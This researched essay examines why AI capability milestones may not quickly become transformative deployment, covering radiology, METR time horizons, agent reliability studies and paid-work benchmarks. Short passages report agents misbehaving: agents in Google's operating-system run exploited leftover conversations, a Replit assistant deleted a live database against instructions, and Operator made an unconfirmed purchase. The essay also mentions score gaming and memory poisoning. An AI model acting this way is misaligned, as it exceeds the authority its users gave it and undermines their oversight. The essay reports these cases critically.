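# From AI capability milestones to transformative deployment

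## What counts as a milestone, and what counts as transformative

An AI capability milestone is a stated level of ability, such as matching experts on a set of tasks, and forecasters try to predict when AI will reach it. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Years may separate the two, and specialists disagree about how many, partly because many of the steps in between happen outside the laboratory. Companies have to turn models into products, and employers, insurers and regulators have to decide what to do with them.

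Radiology has become the standard example of the gap. In 2016, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI soon did so on some tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It was free, ran on a single consumer graphics chip, and could classify a scan in under a second. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models, and Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology* reports that some tools now match trained radiologists at interpreting images and occasionally beat them.

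*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States still rose by about 10% over the decade, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

These figures don't measure AI's effect on radiology. Americans got older and more of them had health insurance, so demand for scans would have grown with or without software. But the figures are evidence against concluding that we should stop training radiologists because AI reads scans better. CheXNet performs one task on one kind of image. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and notes that a model's performance can fall by as much as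 20 percentage points on scans from outside the hospital that supplied its training data. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been speaking purely about image analysis. On that reading, he made a reasonable forecast of a capability milestone, but the forecast alone didn't justify the career advice.

A result like CheXNet's is a capability demonstration, which shows that a system can do something at least once under chosen conditions. A milestone is a general level of ability, and it usually takes many demonstrations to establish that a system has reached one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists the levels that forecasters use. One is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that match or beat the ordinary practitioner in most professions. Another requires systems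 to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. A third is based on scores across ten areas of human cognition, where OpenAI's GPT-4 got 27% and its successor GPT-5 got 57%. Writers call all of these artificial general intelligence (AGI), although a system could easily reach one and miss another. For example, software that outdid the typical accountant and paralegal might still do worse than the best of either.

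### Defining "transformative"

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote the definition to help decide what to fund at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It covers AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects and deliberately leaves open how closely the system resembles a person. A system with large gaps in its abilities would qualify if the things it could do had a large enough effect. Karnofsky's example was AI that speeds up science as a whole by analysing the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments. In a later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Coefficient Giving stressed that it meant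 an extremely large change, larger than people may mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

Karnofsky knew that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it fitted any one of these descriptions:

- It is capable of doing everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and people later credit that technology with driving a transition on the required scale.
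- It is capable of performing, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

He also warned that neither definition strictly implies the other. The jobs-and-wages test, for example, concerns what AI is *capable* of at a given price, so a company could build a system that passes it before the world's offices had changed at all. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the broad one too. For the jobs-and-wages test, that holds only if employers would put the system to work, and much of the argument about timing is about how quickly they would.

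Forecasters who want something measurable often use economic growth. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* discusses research on "explosive growth", defined as world economic growth of more than 30% a year. Growth has been a few percent a year for the last two centuries. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%.

The growth definition is easier to measure because statisticians already publish the numbers, but it is much stricter than the definition by effect. The industrial revolution would fail it, because the growth that followed has never come near 30% a year worldwide. The comparison with the industrial revolution works better in terms of acceleration. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often treat transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up in growth, which takes 3% to 30%. AI that remade the world over sixty years,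 with growth of 5% or 6% a year, could therefore be transformative by Karnofsky's first definition but never count as explosive growth. Some changes on his list might hardly affect output. For example, a government that used AI to watch everyone could alter the course of history without making its country richer.

### Three bars

Much confusion about AI forecasts comes from treating three different achievements as one. The clearest attempt to separate them is a sceptical paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest about AGI. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must already exist and be at work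 on a large scale by 2043.

| Bar | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a task at any price | A system succeeds, however much computing it uses | A demonstration under known conditions |
| AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | Systems can handle almost any job, physical work included, for about what a person costs | The full cost of finished work, across many occupations |
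| AI is actually doing those tasks at scale | Organisations rely on such systems for much of the world's work | Records of hours, wages and output |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover inference (running the trained model), a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the original training bill. They deliberately chose a high figure, above what nine in ten of the world's workers earn, so that their case would not depend on a technicality about price. As a result, an AI worker at $24 an hour would pass their test but still be too expensive for most of the jobs people now do.

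Suppose a laboratory builds a system as intelligent as any human, one that advises governments and writes well-cited scientific papers but needs enormous amounts of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use almost exactly this example. The system clears the first bar but not the second. If it cost $2,500 an hour, say, a drug company might be glad to run it, but a hotel wouldn't use it at the front desk. It could still be transformative by Karnofsky's definition if a few of its discoveries had large enough effects. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept a version of this point, writing that neither cost nor versatility matters when an exceptional task needs doing only once. They set such cases aside because they take the contest to be about AI that does ordinary work in bulk.

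Safe driverless cars everywhere would fail for a different reason. If they took over every driving job in the world at an acceptable price, that would be deployment (regular use on real work) on a huge scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still exclude this case, correctly on the contest's definition, because driving is one kind of work among thousands. Moving from the first bar to the second takes breadth as well as low cost, and success in one occupation is weak evidence of success in the others.

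A system could also be cheap and able to do nearly every job, yet go mostly unused. Its developer might keep it in-house for strategic reasons, or the law might bar it from much of the economy. CheXNet shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It was free to use, so price can't explain why hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its integration into widely used products or workflows, and the onset of measurable effects on society. They observe that computer scientists typically forecast the first and economists the last. So a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The two forecasters may still disagree about a great deal, but nobody can tell until each says which event their date refers to.

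### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

For the path between the bars, the most widely used vocabulary comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish these stages:

- **Invention** is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do.
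- **Innovation** is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person or organisation to use a technology.
- **Diffusion** is the spread of the technology through an economy, along with the changes in habits, organisations and rules that go with it.

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the scheme with law. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool on a large scale is diffusion. The scheme's labels vary slightly across its authors' texts. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, hosted by the World Bank, split the last part into early adoption and "adaptation". In software, individuals making simple apps with an AI code editor are an example of early adoption.

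The distinction between invention and innovation matters in practice. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, nearly a year after the first one came out. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically chose the right kind of model, and use rose dramatically. On this account, the increase came from a change in the product rather than from the ability alone.

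Diffusion has both breadth, which is how many people or firms use a technology, and depth, which is how much of their work it does. A single adoption figure tends to blur the two. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, which is respectable breadth for a medical technology, but in any given practice the software often only assisted with a small subset of scans. The 48% figure is therefore almost no help to a hospital manager deciding how many radiologists to hire.

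Narayanan and Kapoor use these stages to argue that transformative effects will take decades, which others dispute. Readers can use the stages without accepting that timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor also use "transformative" more loosely than Karnofsky does, applying it to electricity and the internet. By their standard, AI could be transformative even if world economic growth stayed below 10% a year.

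Getting from a demonstration to a transformed economy takes several kinds of work. Developers have to turn a model that can succeed once into an agent that does paid work dependably. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, with tools and some authority to act. Running many agents cheaply then takes enough computing, electricity and robots. Firms have to reorganise around agents, while regulators, insurers and customers decide how far to permit and trust them. Even then, whatever work remains slow will limit how fast the whole economy can grow. A few uses of AI, in science or war, might have enormous effects without most of these steps.

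## What an agent must do that a demonstration need not

A demonstration shows that a system can succeed. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent real work also needs to know who picked the task, how many attempts it took, how much the setup helped, who checked the result and what the consequences of a mistake would be. Google's announcement in May 2026 that AI agents had built a computer operating system for $916.92 is a useful example, because Google published a fair amount of detail and outside researchers examined it within days.

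Google (2026) divided the work among 93 subagents, which are copies of a model that run separately on their own assignments. Together they made 15,314 calls to the company's Gemini 3.5 Flash model. The resulting operating system could run the video game Doom, but it lacked much of what people expect from a modern one, including sandboxing, which keeps a faulty or malicious program from affecting the rest of the machine.

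Google chose the task, building a simple operating system, which has many published solutions and, as the company acknowledged, is a standard undergraduate project. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found no sign that Google had compared the agents' code with existing code. They argue that even without direct copying, a model may have memorised the relevant patterns in training, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can build new kinds of software.

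The number of attempts is also unclear. Google described one earlier run that finished suspiciously fast because the agents were reading conversations left over from past runs. Staff then added safeguards against cheating and started again. The $916.92 is the list price of the model's work on the operating system and excludes earlier runs and staff time. If one run in five succeeded, the model's work would cost about $4,600 per successful run, and someone would still have to identify which run had succeeded.

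Google said the agents worked from a single prompt, but also that the instructions "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Rabanser and colleagues take this phrase to describe the prompt for the operating system. In Google's text it appears in a passage about the agents' roles, so the lines may instead be general instructions that would also work for other projects. That would make the result more impressive, but outsiders can't tell because Google hasn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. Google also did the checking. A mistake would have done little harm, since nobody relied on the system for real work.

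The result still has some value. Rabanser and colleagues count it as further evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. Google also offered the same arrangement of agents to subscribers, so others can try it on their own tasks.

The setup used to run a model can make a large difference to its score, even when an independent body verifies it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the score. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%.

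Both scores are genuine, and adapting the setup is legitimate because companies also build software around the models they use. But the 100% measures the model and the adapted setup together. A firm that can pay for similar engineering for its own work might hope for something like the higher score, while one that plugs the model into its existing systems should expect something closer to the lower one.

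### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. To finish 90% of such jobs, it could make only about one mistake in every 950 steps. So an agent can look excellent in a short demonstration and still fail most of the time on a long assignment.

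Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so researchers usually measure its length in time. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the task, then the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon in place of the half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that manages 50% at 16 hours manages 25% at 32 hours. The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do at any required success rate *p*, which is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). With a horizon of 16 hours:

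- an 80% success rate allows tasks of about 5 hours;
- a 90% success rate allows tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes;
- a 99% success rate allows tasks of about 14 minutes.

So if people need an agent to be right 99 times in 100, they may be able to leave it alone for only a quarter of an hour, even if its headline figure is two working days.

### What METR measures

The best-known horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the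 tasks an agent can do, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The procedure addresses several gaps in a typical demonstration. METR adjusts the setup on one group of tasks and takes its scores from a separate, larger group. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which an agent gamed the scoring.

The table compares METR's published horizons, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed them in October 2026, with what the constant-failure-rate formula would predict.

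| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from METR's data | 80% horizon the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min |

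The formula is too optimistic for every model, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3. The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for an AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model can't do certain kinds of work, it will fail some short tasks too, which lowers the task length at which it reaches 80%.

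The disagreement grows at higher success rates. For Mythos Preview, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes, while extending METR's type of curve through its two published points gives about three and a half minutes. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has.

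### When mistakes don't multiply

Mistakes often aren't fatal, because agents can notice and repair them. Coding agents, like programmers, run tests, find bugs and fix them. In the earlier example of a 100-step job with a 1% chance of error at each step, an agent that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts the chance of a lasting error to 0.1% a step. Its chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to about 90%.

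Google's operating system project shows how much repair matters. If each of the 15,314 model calls had carried an independent 0.1% chance of wrecking the project, its chance of success would have been about one in 4.5 million. The project worked because one kind of subagent reviewed the code and another tried to break it, while a scheduled check restarted subagents that got stuck. Such repair requires a way to detect mistakes, which is easier in software than in most work. The mistakes must also be reversible. An agent can rewrite a faulty function, but it can't easily take back a payment or an email to a customer.

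Multiplying agents' separate success rates also assumes that they fail independently, which they may not. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This matters most when agents check work for errors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If both run on the same model and share its blind spots, the figure could be close to 10%, about the same as with one reviewer.

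Doubling the time a task takes a human doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A forecaster who treats every doubling of the horizon as equally difficult will misjudge how fast AI has been improving.

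### The latest horizons

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and measurements of their time horizons became less certain. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks used for the table. For Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that few long tasks have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Statistical choices also matter more. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

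In November 2026, METR extended the range with results from a larger set that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to a report in The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, the constant-failure-rate formula puts the 80% horizon at about 13 hours, and the pattern in the table suggests the true figure is lower.

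The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers used agents. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

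In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading. He estimates that benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His central estimate of the horizon inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from models' scores on a broader index, and researchers may have delegated some tasks that nobody could have done. Still, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week on the same kind of work. METR's trend is good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified technical tasks, but a manager can't use it to determine how long an agent can work unsupervised in a particular office.

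### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. An agent with a 90% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in five tries, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

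Which number matters depends on the job. A mathematician looking for a proof needs only one success, provided a computer can check the candidate proofs, while an airline needs to get every refund right.

The gap between how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time also shows whether its failures are predictable. To simplify GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, suppose it always succeeds on a third of them, always fails on a third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. On a randomly chosen task, it would then succeed at least once in six tries 66% of the time, and in all six tries 34% of the time. If it had an even chance on every task, those figures would be 98% and under 2%. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, but in the first, someone who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could safely delegate them.

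Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a later example in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's tasks included 19 in software engineering that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. This is evidence, as Cotra says, that AI was improving faster than expected. But an employer who handed over the same 19 tasks and had no time to check the results could rely on the model for only four of them.

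### Measuring reliability

Safety engineers have long distinguished reliability from average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) applies their approach to AI agents. First circulated in February 2026 and later extended, it covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each model five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

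They measure consistency partly by whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task, the score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. A task that the agent always completes scores 1, and so does one that it always fails. An even bet scores 0. Compare two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and scores 1, while the other has a 60% chance on every task and scores 0.04. Five runs are few for this purpose, since chance alone would give an agent tossing a fair coin an average score of about 0.2. Further measures compare which actions the agent took, in what order, and how much money and computing it used.

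Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but took them in different orders. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes jobs hard to budget for.

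To measure robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and divided the new success rate by the original, so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt performance more, though the latest models were modestly better. This weakness is odd by human standards, since a clerk who can work around a broken database can usually also tell that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request.

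Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail. An agent that reported 80% confidence on every task and succeeded at 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the failures. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

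Safety here covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the worst kind has a severity of 1. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. For example, an agent that caused the worst kind of harm 1% of the time and otherwise behaved perfectly would score 0.99 on safety.

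Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The three companies' leading models were similarly reliable. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, although their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

One objection is that greater capability will make agents consistent, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle but reply that agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep giving them harder ones. METR's data partly support the objection. The 80% horizon has grown along with the 50% horizon, so a one-hour task that an older model completed only some of the time may now be routine. Capability gains alone therefore help people whose tasks stay the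 same. But competition pushes firms to give agents work near the limit of their ability, where users still can't tell which attempts to trust.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one setup for each, and relies on an AI model to judge rule-breaking. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, so agents in ordinary use could be less consistent than these scores suggest.

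### Unclear goals, questions and authority

Most benchmarks begin after somebody has decided what to do, but in a job, deciding what to do is often the hard part. A manager who asks for "a plan to reduce complaints" may want better service, faster replies or just fewer recorded complaints, and a good employee works out which. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

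METR's November tests included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when software can check a proof or a program but much harder when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was good. Two tests are a small sample, and METR's own staff judged one of them, but both concern the ability that a one-week time horizon doesn't measure.

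An agent also has to decide when to ask for help. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent should get credit for a success when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. An ordinary benchmark would give it zero. How often an agent should ask depends on what questions and mistakes cost. If a question costs $5 of an employee's time and an undetected mistake costs $500, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%. If the mistake costs $10, it should ask only when the chance is above 50%. This rule works only if the agent's confidence separates good attempts from bad ones, and Rabanser and colleagues found little progress on that on GAIA. An agent that separates them poorly either asks about everything, which saves no time, or lets serious mistakes through.

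An agent must also stay within its authority, because it can complete a task by means its owner never allowed. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In Google's first complete run, the agents found and used the old conversations, and nothing in the setup stopped them.

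Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent written procedures as detailed as those for a junior employee, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. The restrictions have to work independently of the agent, so that it can't waive them. They limit both the damage an agent can do and the work it can finish. A person with good judgment can safely have wide authority and use little of it, whereas an agent with narrow permissions must stop whenever a job takes an unexpected turn.

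### Learning on the job

Even an agent with all these abilities would differ from most employees if it didn't improve with experience. METR compares the people whose times it uses as a human baseline to new hires or freelance contractors, who know little about the project when they start. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours. New hires usually catch up in a few months by learning which customers are difficult, which spreadsheet is wrong and whom to ask about it.

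Language models learn mainly during training, when software adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine their behaviour. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time, but that text is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

Developers have mostly worked around this by storing information outside the model. In Google's project, a coordinating agent that had started too many subagents wrote the state of its work into files and shut down, and a fresh copy took over from the files. A workplace agent can similarly keep notes on a customer or a codebase. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills, which are hard to learn from a written document. The agent also has to find the right note at the right moment and recognise when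 it is out of date. Pan and colleagues add that an attacker who can plant false information in an agent's memory can steer what it does later.

The more ambitious approach is to change the model's parameters in response to experience, which is what researchers usually mean by continual learning. A long-standing difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material can damage what it learned before. Workplaces also provide poor training data, because feedback is sparse and often late, and it can be unclear whether a manager's correction applies to one case or to every case like it. If many customers share one model, what it learns from one company's confidential files could also reach that company's competitors.

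In 2026 researchers are building systems that turn their experience into lasting parameter changes, and Pan and colleagues treat these as an open problem for reliability engineering. Because evidence that a system is dependable applies only to the version tested, they recommend treating each update a system makes to itself like a repair to a machine, with a recorded version, new tests, continued monitoring, and human confirmation of important changes. An agent that learned something every day would need requalifying every day, unless its owner could show that the changes were too small to matter.

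Neither METR's horizons nor the tests by Rabanser and colleagues can show how well any of this works, because each run is a separate attempt that doesn't build on earlier ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has based an economic argument on the lack of on-the-job learning. To test for such learning directly, researchers would have to keep the same agent in one job for months, measure how much its work improved, and compare that with the improvement of a person hired on the same day.

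## How agents do on work people are paid for

One direct way to judge an agent is to give it work that professionals are paid to do and check whether a client would accept the result. By early 2026 there were three prominent tests of this kind, and scores on them differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in GDPval, which OpenAI also built, but matched them on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. It ran at a lower reasoning setting on the second test, but that can't explain much of the gap, because no model had scored above about 4% on that test at the time.

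### Three tests of paid work

For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people work largely on computers. Experts in each occupation then wrote 30 tasks for it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and a customer's request. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. The usual headline figure counts both the AI's wins and its ties.

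Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, built a test with messier conditions, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen et al., 2026). Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks. An agent has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers, then answer a question such as whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. An AI model checks the answer against a list of required facts. When the test launched in January, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24%.

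*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that people had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 a sample. The final 240 projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

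| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Judge | Human experts | AI model with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### Why the scores are so far apart

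Task length doesn't explain these results, even though METR relies on a link between length and success in software. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety created the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

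The kind of output matters more. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, which language models do well. One freelance project, by contrast, requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it, all from photographs. The agent has to operate design software and notice when the result looks wrong. Brand and Burnham add that the early tests ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable substitutes.

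An agent also has more ways to fail on a project with many parts. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* breaks down the failures of the first agents tested. About 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

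Agents' results can also depend heavily on whether graders give partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks that are based on professional workflows and have verifiable results. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% with partial credit but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The score may matter to an employer who can cheaply finish the rest of the work, but an employer who wants to hand over the whole job needs the pass rate.

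APEX-Agents is hard partly because its creators used language models to make the tasks more difficult. Brand and Burnham can't tell how unrepresentative of ordinary work this made them. They also suspect that the test's unwieldy set of 79 tools held models back. A 30% score therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of a lawyer's work.

The human grading adds further uncertainty. It isn't clear whether GDPval's experts judge as a paying customer would or are swayed by presentation. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because evaluators who fail nearly every project will agree most of the time even if they disagree about which few succeed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

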